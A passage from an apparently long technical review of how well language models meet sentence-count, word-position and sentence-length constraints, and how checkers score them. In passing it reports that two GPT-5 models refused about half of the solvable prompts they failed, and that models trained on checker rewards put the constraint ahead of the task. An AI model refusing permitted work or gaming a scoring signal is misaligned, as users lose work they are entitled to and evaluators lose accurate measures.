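| 50% | 50.0% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 22% |
| 97% | 94.2% | 50% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of compliant outputs, a perfect model would score 97%. For a model that truly complies 99% of the time, about three in four recorded failures would be false. A ranking of models that all score around 96% would depend heavily on the checker. If all the checker's errors were wrong acceptances instead, a perfect model would score 100%, and weaker models would appear slightly better in the ranking than they are.

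The formula also assumes that errors are random, but segmentation errors are systematic. A splitter that mishandles numbered lists does so every time, so a model that often writes them loses points on every run, and averaging over more samples won't remove the loss. Errors also accumulate when a prompt has several constraints. If eight verdicts each had an independent 3% chance of being a wrong rejection, a flawless answer would pass all eight only 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The real loss is probably smaller, because one bad split tends to spoil several verdicts on the same answer.

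Checker errors matter most for high-scoring models, which are also the quickest to audit. A model that scores 96% on 500 prompts has 20 failures, which a person can read in an hour.

### Which part of the response counts

A checker has to find where the answer starts and stops before splitting it. Zhan and colleagues score all visible output, including any heading or opening line. When scoring IFBench, Ai2, which released the benchmark, first removes a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning. It generally reports the all-pass rate under the loose rule. Fu and colleagues also separate the reasoning from the final answer.

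Vasileva asks models to put their answers between answer tags and scores only what is inside. If a response contains several tagged answers, her program scores the last, so a model can revise its answer. It accepts an opening tag without a closing one, so an answer that breaks off early can still earn credit. It strips bold type, italics and heading marks, but keeps bullets and tables. If there are no tags, it scores the whole response, which may include pages of working.

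Twelve of her 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time. The other three did so much less often:

| Model | Responses with tags | All-pass rate | Highest possible all-pass rate among tagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 39.4% | about 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 22.4% | about 31% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 7.2% | about 11% |

The last column divides the all-pass rate by the share of responses with tags, which assumes that every untagged response failed. Missing tags could account for most of Gemini's failures. Its tagged answers might have passed more often than those of GPT-5.5, the overall leader at 64.2%, though they may also have come mostly from the easier prompts. Missing tags explain little of Kimi's low score, since its tagged answers passed at most about one time in nine.

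The per-constraint rates also suggest that the scored text included planning. Several paragraphs of planning can break a word count, a sentence count and a ban on some letter, so responses that include planning should fail many constraints at once, leaving only a small gap between the per-constraint rate and the all-pass rate. These three models have the smallest gaps of the 15, between 0 and 8.3 percentage points, while the others range from 12.4 to 34.0. Separate scores for tagged and untagged responses would be a much better test.

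Vasileva counts leaked working as a failure to follow instructions in its own right. That is fair if another program will process the response, because the missing tags will cause problems for that program too. It is less fair as a measure of whether a model can write exactly five sentences. A person using a chat assistant never asks for answer tags, and the interface usually separates the working from the answer. A benchmark that includes tag use in its sentence-count score mixes two abilities that an evaluator could easily report separately.

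Extra text around an answer matters more for some constraints than for others. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments on exact word counts, fewer than 0.4% of outputs began with a phrase like "Here is", so opening lines explain almost none of the failures. Another of their tests required the whole output to be valid JSON with a given set of keys. Under the plainest wording, 86.9% of outputs from six models failed because a program couldn't parse them, and almost none failed because of wrong keys. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on this test but 100% when asked in equally plain words for an answer of 8 to 12 words. Many of the failing outputs probably contained valid JSON inside a code block or next to a line of explanation.

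Faults in the evaluator's software can also make a model seem to disobey instructions. When Zhan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 12 words, the saved answers averaged 2.9 words. The limit on output length can't have caused this, since no saved answer came near it. The team had not kept the raw responses, so they could not rule out that their program had saved only part of each one. They excluded this model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which showed the same pattern, from their main comparisons.

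### Programs and model judges

Many of these difficulties arise because the rules are crude. One alternative is to have a language model do the checking. FollowBench, which adds up to five constraints to a prompt one at a time, uses GPT-4 to judge its open-ended constraints. *LexInstructEval* describes research on combinations of constraints, the subject of the benchmark ComplexBench, as also relying mainly on model judges.

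A language model is a doubtful judge of counts because it may miscount for the same reasons as the model it is judging. Vasileva calls this circular, because a judge has most trouble with many constraints at once, which is also where the models under test fail most. *LexInstructEval* adds that judges tend to prefer longer outputs, which is a problem when the constraint limits length. A capable reasoning model could reduce its errors by listing and numbering the sentences, but a program does this faster and gives the same result every time.

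The advantage of using a language model as a judge is in segmenting the text. A good model doesn't treat "Dr." as the end of a sentence or a heading as part of the paragraph below it. An evaluator could therefore ask the model only to mark the boundaries and use a program to do the counting. People could then check the marked boundaries, which they can't do if the model reports only a total.

A program that checks only structure will accept invented words as well as repetition such as "Banana. Banana. Banana." When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for words with particular letters in particular places, it made some up, such as "coordinasor". They checked the outputs against an English word list, to which they had to add eight rare words, including "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious". A word list can't show whether a whole passage is coherent, so they asked GPT-4 to rate coherence from 1 to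 10 and averaged three ratings. GPT-4 rated its own passages about as highly as the human-written ones, but this result would be more convincing if a different judge had done the rating.

Judging quality matters even more when the checker's result is used as a training signal. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, and suggest adding a second reward from a model of human preferences.

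## How many sentences the output has

After splitting a text into sentences, a checker needs only one comparison to test a sentence count constraint. The request may require the count to equal the target, come close to it or stay on one side of it. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has templates for exact, approximate, maximum and range constraints, intended for a set of 30,000 training examples with many constraints in each. Its program counts the sentences in an existing answer, derives a constraint that the answer meets, and picks one of six to eight templates at random to express it. As in COLLIE, at least one real text therefore meets each target. RECAST has no template for a minimum, which COLLIE and IFEval both use.

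The table applies all five variants to the same ten invented answers, which have 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11 sentences. Four variants use Guo and colleagues' wording with the numbers filled in, and the minimum follows COLLIE's wording.

| Variant | Wording | Counts that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Your response must contain exactly 8 sentences." | 8 | 30% |
| Maximum | "Use no more than 8 sentences." | 8 or fewer | 60% |
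| Minimum | "Generate a paragraph with at least 8 sentences." | 8 or more | 70% |
| Range | "Keep your answer to 7–9 sentences." | 7 to 9 | 70% |
| Approximate | "Aim for approximately 8 sentences (±2)." | 6 to 10 | 90% |

Allowing one sentence either way more than doubles the pass rate. The two bounds are easier than the exact target for a simple arithmetical reason. An answer with 8 sentences passes both of them, and any other answer passes exactly one, so for any set of answers:

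pass rate (at most 8) + pass rate (at least 8) = 100% + pass rate (exactly 8)

Even if no answer had exactly eight sentences, at least half would fall on the same side of eight and so pass one of the two bounds. With a real model, the gap in pass rates between a bound and an exact count is probably wider, because a bound lets the model leave a margin.

Only one of the six templates for approximate constraints gives a numerical tolerance, ±2. The others use "around" or "give or take a few", so whoever writes the checker has to choose a number. A fixed tolerance of two sentences is very loose for a target of 4, where it accepts anything from 2 to 6, and fairly strict for a target of 20. For word counts, Guo and colleagues have a template that allows 20% either way. The same tolerance wouldn't work for short texts measured in sentences, since 20% of four sentences is less than one, which makes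 the constraint exact.

### GPT-4 and other models of 2023

Chen and Wan tested whether models could write an exact number of sentences when the prompt set no topic or other constraint. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with six open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters: two Llama 2 chat models, two versions of Vicuna (a chatbot built on an earlier Llama), Mistral and Falcon. Each of the 1,000 prompts had a random target from 5 to 20 and a wording from a short list, such as "Write a story with exactly 12 sentences". Chen and Wan wrote their own prompts because the models might have seen published story datasets in training.

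The open models ran on the whole set five times at a temperature of 0.8, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. Their accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between runs. The GPT models ran once, at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. The difference in settings may have lowered the open models' accuracy.

In the table, the average miss among failures is the average error divided by the share of answers that failed, since exact answers add nothing to the error. The last row is a baseline program that always writes 12 sentences, whatever the target.

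| Model | Exact accuracy | Average error (sentences) | Average miss among failures | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 1.35 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 4.95 | 7.0 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 28.5% | 1.53 | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.9% | 2.93 | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 5.04 | 5.7 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.5% | 5.97 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.8% | 5.11 | 5.5 | 0.38 |
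| Falcon 7B | 6.0% | 7.19 | 7.7 | 0.16 |
| Always 12 sentences | 6.3% | 4.00 | 4.3 | – |

GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 model hit the target about equally often, but GPT-4 typically missed by two sentences and Llama by seven. Llama's average error was larger than that of the program that always writes 12 sentences, although Llama hit the exact target nearly five times as often. It seems to have kept count well in some answers and been far off in others.

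A few extremely long answers could produce this pattern. The table reports Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to such outliers. Kendall's tau is much less sensitive because it depends only on whether, in each pair of answers, the one with the higher target is also longer. Tau is usually lower than Pearson correlation, as it was for GPT-4 (0.80 against 0.93). For the larger Llama model, tau was slightly higher (0.74 against 0.72), which would be expected if a few extremely long answers had lowered the Pearson correlation.

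The average error also sets a floor on how the GPT models would have done with a looser target. Let f be the share of answers that fail and s the share that miss by three sentences or more. Every other failure misses by at least one sentence, so the average error is at least (f − s) + 3s, and therefore

s ≤ (average error − f) / 2

For GPT-4 this gives (1.53 − 0.715) / 2, or about 41%, so at least 59% of its answers were within two sentences of the target. For GPT-3.5, at least 66% were. For the larger Llama model, the calculation gives no lower bound above zero. A user who wanted roughly a dozen sentences would have been much better off with GPT-4 than with this Llama model, though the two score about the same on exact accuracy.

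Three of the other open models barely beat the baseline on accuracy, and Falcon fell just short of it. All four had larger average errors than the baseline, so the number in the prompt can't have affected the length of their answers much.

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which is odd because it was clearly better at hitting word counts and at putting a word in a given sentence. The gap of 4.9 percentage points is probably not luck, since with 1,000 prompts per model the standard error of the difference is about two points. Segmentation may be part of the explanation. Most of the wordings ask for a story, and stories contain dialogue, which some splitters break into too many sentences. If GPT-4 wrote more dialogue, it would have lost more points this way. This is only a guess, as Chen and Wan don't name their splitter.

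They also don't separate answers with too many sentences from answers with too few, or report errors by target. We therefore can't tell from their results whether models tend to overshoot, or whether a target of 20 sentences is harder to meet than one of 5. Reporting the average signed error would help with the first question, and breaking down errors by target would answer the second.

Chen and Wan also had the open models count the sentences in their own finished answers. The correlation with the program's counts was 0.91 for the larger Llama model, 0.77 for the smaller one, and 0.35 or lower for the other four. The larger Llama model could evidently estimate the length of its finished answers fairly well, even though they were often the wrong length.

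### Sentence counts in COLLIE's paragraphs

Yao and colleagues ran COLLIE in July 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B. COLLIE never tests a sentence count alone, and two of its paragraph structures combine one with a rule about sentence length:

| Required paragraph, with example targets | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Vicuna and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 sentences, each with at least 15 words | partial success, in a group of tasks with pass rates of 40% to 70% | no satisfactory results |
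| Exactly 4 sentences, each with 10 to 15 words | very difficult | very difficult |

The second structure also limits the length of every sentence, which alone could account for a large part of the difference, so these results don't establish that exact counts are much harder than minimums. If a model kept each sentence within 10 to 15 words 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four sentences would pass only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even if the model never miscounted its sentences. GPT-4 also had partial success, in the same 40% to 70% band, with paragraphs that needed an exact number of sentences and a given last word for each, so it could sometimes produce an exact count, at least for small targets.

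Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that exact targets are harder to meet than ranges, and ranges harder than single bounds. This order is plausible, and the arithmetic above supports it, but their evidence is weak because their exact target is a number of characters in one sentence and their range is a number of words in each sentence of a paragraph. A fair test would keep the task and the number fixed and change only "exactly" to "at least" or "between".

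### Models of 2026

By 2026, models could easily write an exact number of sentences when that was the only constraint. The 15 models in Vasileva's benchmark together passed 100% of such prompts, rounded to a whole percent. Even if one model was responsible for every failure, it must have passed at least about 92% of the time. The models range from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

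Results were similar for another of her constraints, which requires a set number of sentences whose first letters spell a word such as DREAM. The models passed 99% of the time when it was the only constraint. The word may make counting easier, because the model only has to write one sentence for each letter.

The rise from about 30% in 2023 to 100% overstates the progress somewhat, because the tasks differ. Vasileva illustrates the constraint with a target of 6 sentences, while Chen and Wan used targets of up to 20. If a model had a 5% chance of losing count at each sentence, it would hit a target of 6 about 74% of the time and a target of 20 only 36%. The perfect score is a little surprising, because Vasileva had tried to drop constraints that models almost always passed.

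Across all her prompts, which have between one and twelve constraints, the pass rate for exact sentence counts was 54%. Many of the failures appear to have missed by more than one sentence. Her partial-credit score for this constraint averaged about 20 percentage points above the pass rate. Passing answers earn full credit, so those 20 points came from the 46% that failed, which averaged about 0.43 out of 1. If her program gives credit for sentences as it does for words, an answer with five sentences instead of six earns 0.83. One-sentence misses could then make up at most about half of the failures, even if the others earned nothing.

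Some of the worse failures had little to do with counting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable prompts they failed, and a two-sentence refusal misses a target of six by four. If a response had no answer tags, the program scored any planning along with the answer, which would have made the miss larger. The 54% is a fair estimate of how often a user with several requirements would get the right number of sentences from these models, but it understates how well they can count.

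The results of *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seem to conflict with this. The study looked for prompt changes that make a model keep its answer short. A language model edited questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" by adding, removing or replacing one idea at a time, and a program checked whether each new answer had fewer than 50 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the results to write a list of good and bad strategies for each model tested. For GPT-5, it recommended low word limits and described sentence and character counts as unreliable, giving "Set response to 4 sentences" as an example.

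The program never counted sentences, however. Four sentences of 15 words come to 60 words, so GPT-5 could obey that instruction and still fail the test. The result shows that a sentence limit is a poor way to enforce a word limit, but it doesn't establish Gemini's explanation that models struggle with sentence counts. The other example in the list, a maximum of 100 characters, is harder to dismiss, since an answer that short would have far fewer than 50 words. Yet the list for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, recommends character limits as effective, and the one for OpenAI's o4-mini recommends stating a number of sentences. Kalibhat and colleagues would have had to count the sentences in the same answers to find out how well GPT-5 keeps to four.

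## Where a given word stands

A model can write exactly eight sentences and still put a required word in the wrong one. Word-position constraints come in several kinds, and a model's score on one kind poorly predicts its score on another. *ConInstruct* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicting instructions, has separate constraints for the order of two keywords, whether keywords share a sentence, and which sentence or paragraph must contain a keyword.

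### What each requirement demands

| Requirement | What the model must track | How far ahead it must plan |
|---|---|---|
| Word a before word b | whether a has appeared yet | hardly at all |
| w anywhere in the k-th sentence | the number of the current sentence | within that sentence, which needs room for w |
| w as the first word of a sentence | where a sentence begins | not at all |
| w as the last word of a sentence | whether the sentence can stop after w | a phrase or clause that leads up to w |
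| w as the m-th word of the k-th sentence | the sentence number and the word number | the m − 1 words before w |

A model asked to write "walk" before "house" only has to avoid "house" until it has written "walk". To put a word in the fourth sentence, it has to keep count of its sentences and write at least four. It can start a sentence with a given word and fit the rest to it, but to finish with that word, it has to make everything before the word fit and then end the sentence there.

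Requiring a word at an exact position in a given sentence combines these difficulties. Suppose a user wants a story with "rain" as the sixth word of the second sentence, which in COLLIE's notation is pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, 6) = "rain". The model writes "The cat slept." and begins its second sentence with "Nobody in the house". Those are four words, so exactly one more must come before "rain".

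| Continuation | Result |
|---|---|
| "heard rain until morning." | pass: "rain" is word 6 |
| "heard the rain." | fail: "rain" is word 7 |
| "could …" | dead end: "could rain" makes no sense after "Nobody" |

The continuation that fails by one word is probably also the most natural, since English speakers usually write "heard the rain". The model has to choose a fifth word that fits the sixth. Earlier, it had to avoid "Nobody woke.", which would have ended the sentence after two words.

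A text that has "rain" at an exact position in its second sentence also has "rain" in that sentence. On the same outputs, the pass rate for placing a word at the exact position therefore cannot exceed the pass rate for placing it in the right sentence.

### Word order and sentence number in 2023

Chen and Wan tested two of these requirements with 1,000 prompts each. For InSen(w, k), they drew k from 1 to 10 and w from a list of common words such as "cat", "run" and "quickly", and asked for a story or paragraph with w in the k-th sentence. For word order, they asked for a single sentence with one listed word before another. The last row of the table shows results for a baseline program that always writes ten sentences, uses the required word only in the fifth, and puts pairs of words in random order.

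| Model | Right sentence | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Right word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 89.9% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.2% | 62.4% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.1% | 68.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.0% | 57.0% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 43.9% | 55.9% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.7% | 43.4% | 55.2% | 63.6% | 47.8% |
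| Vicuna 7B | 19.4% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 16.2% | 31.4% | 41.4% | 50.3% | 44.7% |
| Baseline | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

All six open models scored near chance on word order, although it requires the least tracking. They probably put the two words in whichever order made the sentence easier to write, which would match a randomly chosen required order about half the time. Scores can fall slightly below 50% because a sentence that omits either word fails regardless of order. The larger Llama 2 model matched GPT-3.5 at finding the right sentence but trailed it by 40 percentage points on order, so the amount of tracking alone doesn't predict which tasks are hard for a model.

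Chen and Wan conclude that the models can insert the word but lack "sentence positioning", the ability to tell which sentence is the k-th. The stronger models' failures support this. GPT-3.5 failed 62.9% of the time, but the word was in a sentence next to the right one in half of those failures, and in 63% of GPT-4's. In a separate test that only required certain keywords to appear in a sentence, every model included at least 87% of the keywords, and the GPT models included about 99%.

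The evidence is less clear for the weaker models. Mistral, Falcon and the two Vicuna models did worse than the baseline when a miss of three sentences still counted as a pass. They may have used the word near the start regardless of the position requested, or stopped before the eighth or ninth sentence. If they stopped early, they failed to write enough text rather than losing count.

InSen is also easier to satisfy with some words than with others, because it allows the word to appear in other sentences too. A story about a cat may mention the cat in most of its sentences, and a text with "cat" in every sentence passes for any k up to its number of sentences. A text is unlikely to repeat "roughly" as often. An evaluator could remove the advantage of words like "cat" by also requiring that the word appear in no other sentence.

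### Can models recognize the right sentence afterwards?

Chen and Wan then showed the open models their own outputs and asked whether each output met its constraint. They compared the yes-or-no answers with the program's results and reported an F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of compliant outputs that got a "yes". They took a high score as a sign that a model understands the constraint, and found that models with higher scores tended to comply more often.

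However, a model can get a respectable F1 score by answering "yes" every time. If a share p of its outputs comply, then a share p of its "yes" answers are correct and every compliant output gets a "yes", so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The table compares this value with the reported scores, using each model's pass rate from the previous table as p.

| Model | Right sentence: reported | Right sentence: always "yes" | Word order: reported | Word order: always "yes" |
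|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 54.2 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8 | 38.5 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 36.8 | 35.6 | 59.0 | 64.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.6 | 27.9 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.7 | 32.6 | 3.3 | 65.7 |

Apart from Vicuna 7B, the models scored about as well as they would have by always approving their own work, or a little worse. The formula also explains why the scores rise with compliance, since F1 grows with p even if the model never checks anything. These results are therefore no evidence that the models could recognize the right sentence in a finished text. The larger Llama 2 model estimated the total number of sentences fairly well, but that doesn't require finding any particular one.

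### Why GPT-4 led here but not on sentence counts

GPT-4 put a given word in the right sentence, the task called InSen, almost twice as often as GPT-3.5, but it was slightly worse at writing an exact number of sentences. Chen and Wan suggest that better reasoning helped GPT-4 count sentences. That would explain its lead on InSen, but better counting should also have helped it write the right number of sentences.

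The two tests use different targets: k runs from 1 to 10, while the sentence counts run from 5 to 20. A simple model shows whether this could account for the reversal. Suppose a model keeps count correctly through each sentence with probability q, so that it reaches target k without a slip with probability qᵏ. Averaged over k from 1 to 10, GPT-4's InSen score implies q = 0.94, and GPT-3.5's implies q = 0.81. With targets from 5 to 20, the same values predict these scores:

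| Model | Exact sentence count, predicted | Exact sentence count, actual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 33.4% |

Higher targets lower both predictions but leave GPT-4 well ahead, so the mismatch in targets can't explain the result. GPT-3.5 did three times as well on sentence counts as the model predicts. It may have estimated the overall length of a story, as a person can write about a page without counting lines. It would then often come close to the right total, and sometimes hit it, without keeping count of its sentences.

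GPT-4's shortfall on exact sentence counts could come from how it ends stories. If it puts "cat" in the fourth sentence as asked, adding an extra sentence at the end would make the count wrong but wouldn't change the InSen result. Repeating the given word may also have helped GPT-4 on InSen. A fair comparison would ask for exactly eight sentences with a given word only in the eighth, and score both requirements on the same answers.

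### Beginnings, endings and the places between

Yao and colleagues found a large difference between the two ends of a sentence when they ran COLLIE in 2023. Four of its structures fix the place of a word or a sentence:

| Required output | GPT-4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph whose sentences all begin with a given word | 100% | little difficulty for most |
| A paragraph with a given last word for each sentence | 40% to 60% | no satisfactory results |
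| A passage with a given last sentence for each paragraph | partial success, in the 40% to 70% band | no satisfactory results |
| A sentence of a given length with fixed words at three places, such as 3, 7 and 10 | very difficult | very difficult |

The same pattern held for letters within words. Models could easily put a given word or letter first, only GPT-4 could put one last, and no model could put one at an arbitrary position.

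A required first word is easy because the model writes it before the rest of the sentence and can fit the later words to it. If every sentence must begin with "soft", the model can write "Soft light filled the room" or "Soft drinks are bad for teeth". If the last word must be "math", the model has to write a phrase that "math" can complete, such as "She had always liked", and then put a full stop after "math", even though many other words could follow, such as "class" or "and".

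However, the gap is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the paragraph structure requires every sentence to end correctly. If the paragraph has two sentences and GPT-4 ends each one correctly with independent probability p, it passes with probability p². A pass rate of 40% to 60% then corresponds to 63% to 77% per sentence, and the per-sentence rate would be higher for longer paragraphs. The paragraph must also have the right number of sentences, while the structure for first words allows any number.

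Passages with fixed last sentences give a further reason to doubt that grammar is the whole explanation. If a paragraph must end with "I sit.", the model can write that sentence after any full stop and then start a new paragraph. The required words don't have to complete a phrase, yet GPT-4 still failed at least 30% of the time. Inexact copying may account for some of these failures, because some of the required sentences are long and awkward. A single wrong ending also fails the whole passage.

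Yao and colleagues tried two kinds of help, but neither made the sentence with three fixed words manageable. In one experiment, they used a program to give GPT-4 feedback on what was wrong with its answer, then had it try again. Its average over all of COLLIE rose from about half to 66% and then levelled off, while the fixed-word sentences remained difficult. The overall result was about the same when they drew five answers and counted a prompt as solved if any of them passed, so the feedback may have added little beyond extra attempts. In a preliminary experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, they put a solved example before each prompt. GPT-4's overall score went from 40.7% to 39.4%, and GPT-3.5's from 23.1% to 23.6%. Yao and colleagues infer that the models understood the constraints but had trouble writing text that met them.

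### Counting from the end

COLLIE's negative positions allow a request such as "mankind" as the third-to-last word. A model doesn't need to know the length of the whole sentence to satisfy it. It can write "mankind" wherever the word fits, add exactly two words and stop, as in "Nothing else will save mankind from itself." Small models still fail almost every time. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, tested prompts of this kind, based on COLLIE, on several models with at most about a billion parameters:

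| Model | Failures without instruction tuning | Failures with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| A diffusion model, unconstrained | 97.5% | – |
| A diffusion model with enforced constraints | 0% | – |

The unconstrained diffusion model doesn't write from left to right, yet it failed as often as GPT-2 and Llama. This counts against Cardei and colleagues' explanation that those two models failed because they write left to right. The difference came from enforcing the constraint. After each refinement step, their method looks for token probabilities that are close to the model's own and whose most likely text satisfies the constraint, and continues from there. The design therefore nearly guarantees a failure rate of zero. The more informative result is that enforcement preserved the quality of the text. A language model judged the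 constrained sentences more coherent than the unconstrained ones (65.1 against 34.8), although they were somewhat less predictable to GPT-2.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* proves that finding a left-to-right model's single most probable text is NP-hard when each position has its own list of allowed tokens. This is true even if the only requirement is that the text end at a given position. The proof constructs a model that writes a fixed-length string of zeros and ones, with every string equally likely, and can stop right after it only if the string satisfies a given logical formula. Finding the most probable text that ends there would then solve the formula, which no known method can do efficiently in general. As with exact sampling, this difficulty doesn't prevent a model from writing one acceptable sentence with "rain" as its sixth word.

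### Sentence numbers that training left out

Correct placement can also depend on which sentence numbers a model was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained T5, an older Google model, on about 98,000 five-sentence stories, with requests to put two phrases in given sentences. On new stories, it put both phrases in the right sentences 98.7% of the time, and adding their external tracker raised this only to 98.8%. It also kept four phrases in the requested order in 97.0% of stories.

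They then trained T5 only on requests for the third, fourth and fifth sentences and tested it on requests for the first and second.

| Model | Phrases that appeared anywhere | Phrases in the right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 95.7% | 19.7% |
| T5 with the tracker | 98.3% | 97.7% |

T5 still used nearly all the phrases but put fewer than one in five in the requested sentence, about as many as random placement in a five-sentence story would get right. It had apparently learned "3", "4" and "5" as separate labels, without a general procedure for counting to a number. The tracker signals when the requested sentence begins, so the model can respond to the same signal whatever the number.

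This is the clearest evidence from these early tests that a model can score high on position without being able to count, because the phrases, the stories and the kind of request all stayed the same. Chat models have seen far more varied requests than T5 had, so one shouldn't expect them to fail on the first sentence. An equivalent test for them would use positions that users seldom request, such as the 37th sentence.

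In the same experiments, repeated words make a constraint on order harder to judge. When asked to put "hated" before "stupid", T5 wrote a story in which "stupid" came first, then "hated", then "stupid" again. A reader could find the requested order there, but Wang and colleagues count the story as a failure because their program compares where each phrase first occurs.

### Positional templates in IFBench

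Pyatkin and colleagues included several positional templates in IFBench:

| Template | An answer that passes |
|---|---|
| A keyword in the N-th sentence | "The cat slept. Rain fell." for "rain" in sentence 2 |
| A keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence | "The cat slept. Nobody heard rain." for "rain" as word 3 of sentence 2 |
| A keyword as both the second and the second-to-last word of the response | "The rain kept falling, and we loved the rain anyway." |
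| The last word of each sentence as the first word of the next | "We waited for rain. Rain came at night. Night passed slowly." |
| The same word at the start and end of each paragraph | "Rain fell all night, and by morning we were tired of rain." |

The template that links sentences doesn't fix any word in advance, so the model can end a sentence naturally and start the next with the same word, provided that word can begin a sentence. This makes the template much easier than COLLIE's fixed endings, though a sentence that ends in "it" or "them" makes the next one awkward to start. The template with a keyword near both ends is stricter because it requires one suitable word before the keyword's first occurrence and exactly one after its last. An added "Hope this helps!" would violate the constraint.

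The loose rule that Ai2 generally uses for IFBench can be too lenient about which sentence a keyword is in, because it also checks the answer with its first line removed. Suppose the keyword should be in the third sentence but is in the fourth, and the first sentence is on its own line. Removing that line makes the fourth sentence the third, so the answer passes.

Pyatkin and colleagues report scores by category, and the categories mix word-position templates with unrelated ones. The category that includes placing a keyword as the m-th word also has templates for palindromes and for words of prime length, and the category that includes placing a keyword in the N-th sentence also has one for alliteration. So a change in a category's score, even a large one after training, can't be attributed to word position.

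The closest measurement for 2026 models is Vasileva's test of a constraint on the first letters of successive sentences. The models she tested almost always met it when it was the only constraint, so the beginnings of sentences seem to give current models little trouble. A test of harder positions could distinguish failures to count words from failures to count sentences by varying the sentence number m with the word position k fixed at 1, then varying k with m fixed at 1.

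## How long a specified sentence is

To make "rain" the sixth word of a sentence, a model has to count five words. To write a sentence of exactly twelve words, it has to keep counting to the end and have a finished sentence when the count runs out. Requests about length come in four kinds, which differ in what a single miscount costs:

| Kind | Example | Effect of one extra word in the second sentence |
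|---|---|---|
| One named sentence | "The third sentence must have 12 words." | none, unless the request names the second sentence |
| Every sentence | "Each sentence must have 12 words." | breaks the constraint, however good the other sentences are |
| Lengths relative to one another | "Each sentence must have 3 more words than the last." | changes the step into the second sentence and possibly the step out of it |
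| The whole response | "The text must have 48 words." | none, if a later sentence is one word shorter |

Only a limit on the whole response lets the model make up for an error in one sentence elsewhere in the text.

### A miscount in a chain of lengths

Suppose a user wants four sentences, the first with 6 words and each later one 3 words longer than the one before. The targets are 6, 9, 12 and 15 words. In general, the k-th sentence needs a + (k − 1)d words, where a is the length of the first sentence and d is the step. If a model writes one word too many in a sentence, it can either return to the original targets or keep making each sentence 3 words longer than the last.

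| What the model does | Lengths | Steps | Wrong steps | Sentences off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | 6, 9, 12, 15 | +3, +3, +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a word to the second sentence, then returns to the targets | 6, 10, 12, 15 | +4, +2, +3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds a word to the second sentence, then keeps adding three | 6, 10, 13, 16 | +4, +3, +3 | 1 | 3 |
| Adds a word to the first sentence, then returns to the targets | 7, 9, 12, 15 | +2, +3, +3 | 1 | 1 |
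| Adds a word to the first sentence, then keeps adding three | 7, 10, 13, 16 | +3, +3, +3 | 0 | 4 |

All four flawed texts fail the user's request. The last would pass if the user had specified only the step, not the first length. The model could then recover from a first sentence that was too long, provided it had an accurate count of the words. It couldn't recover from a second sentence that was too long, because the text would already contain a wrong step. If a checker gives partial credit, the better way to recover depends on whether the checker scores steps or lengths.

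A segmentation error causes a similar problem. If "Dr." is the fourth word of the twelve-word sentence and the splitter ends the sentence there, the checker counts lengths of 6, 9, 4, 8 and 15 instead of 6, 9, 12 and 15. Three of the four steps between lengths are then wrong, even though a reader would accept the text.

### T5 with and without a running count

In 2021, Wang and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of whether models can control the length of a specified sentence. They used five-sentence stories from the ROCStories dataset, as they did for word positions. A program picked key phrases out of each story and recorded which sentence each phrase was in and how long that sentence was. These facts became the request, so the original story was always a valid answer. In one request, "longest grocery trip" had to appear in a first sentence of 12 words and "line forever"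 in a fourth sentence of 9.

The researchers trained T5 on such requests, once on its own and once with their tracker. Both versions read the same request.

| Request | T5 | T5 with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Two phrases in given sentences | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| The same, with an exact length for each phrase's sentence | 18.5% | 84.5% |
| Lengths may be off by one | 67.6% | 97.0% |
| Lengths may be off by two | 89.2% | 98.9% |

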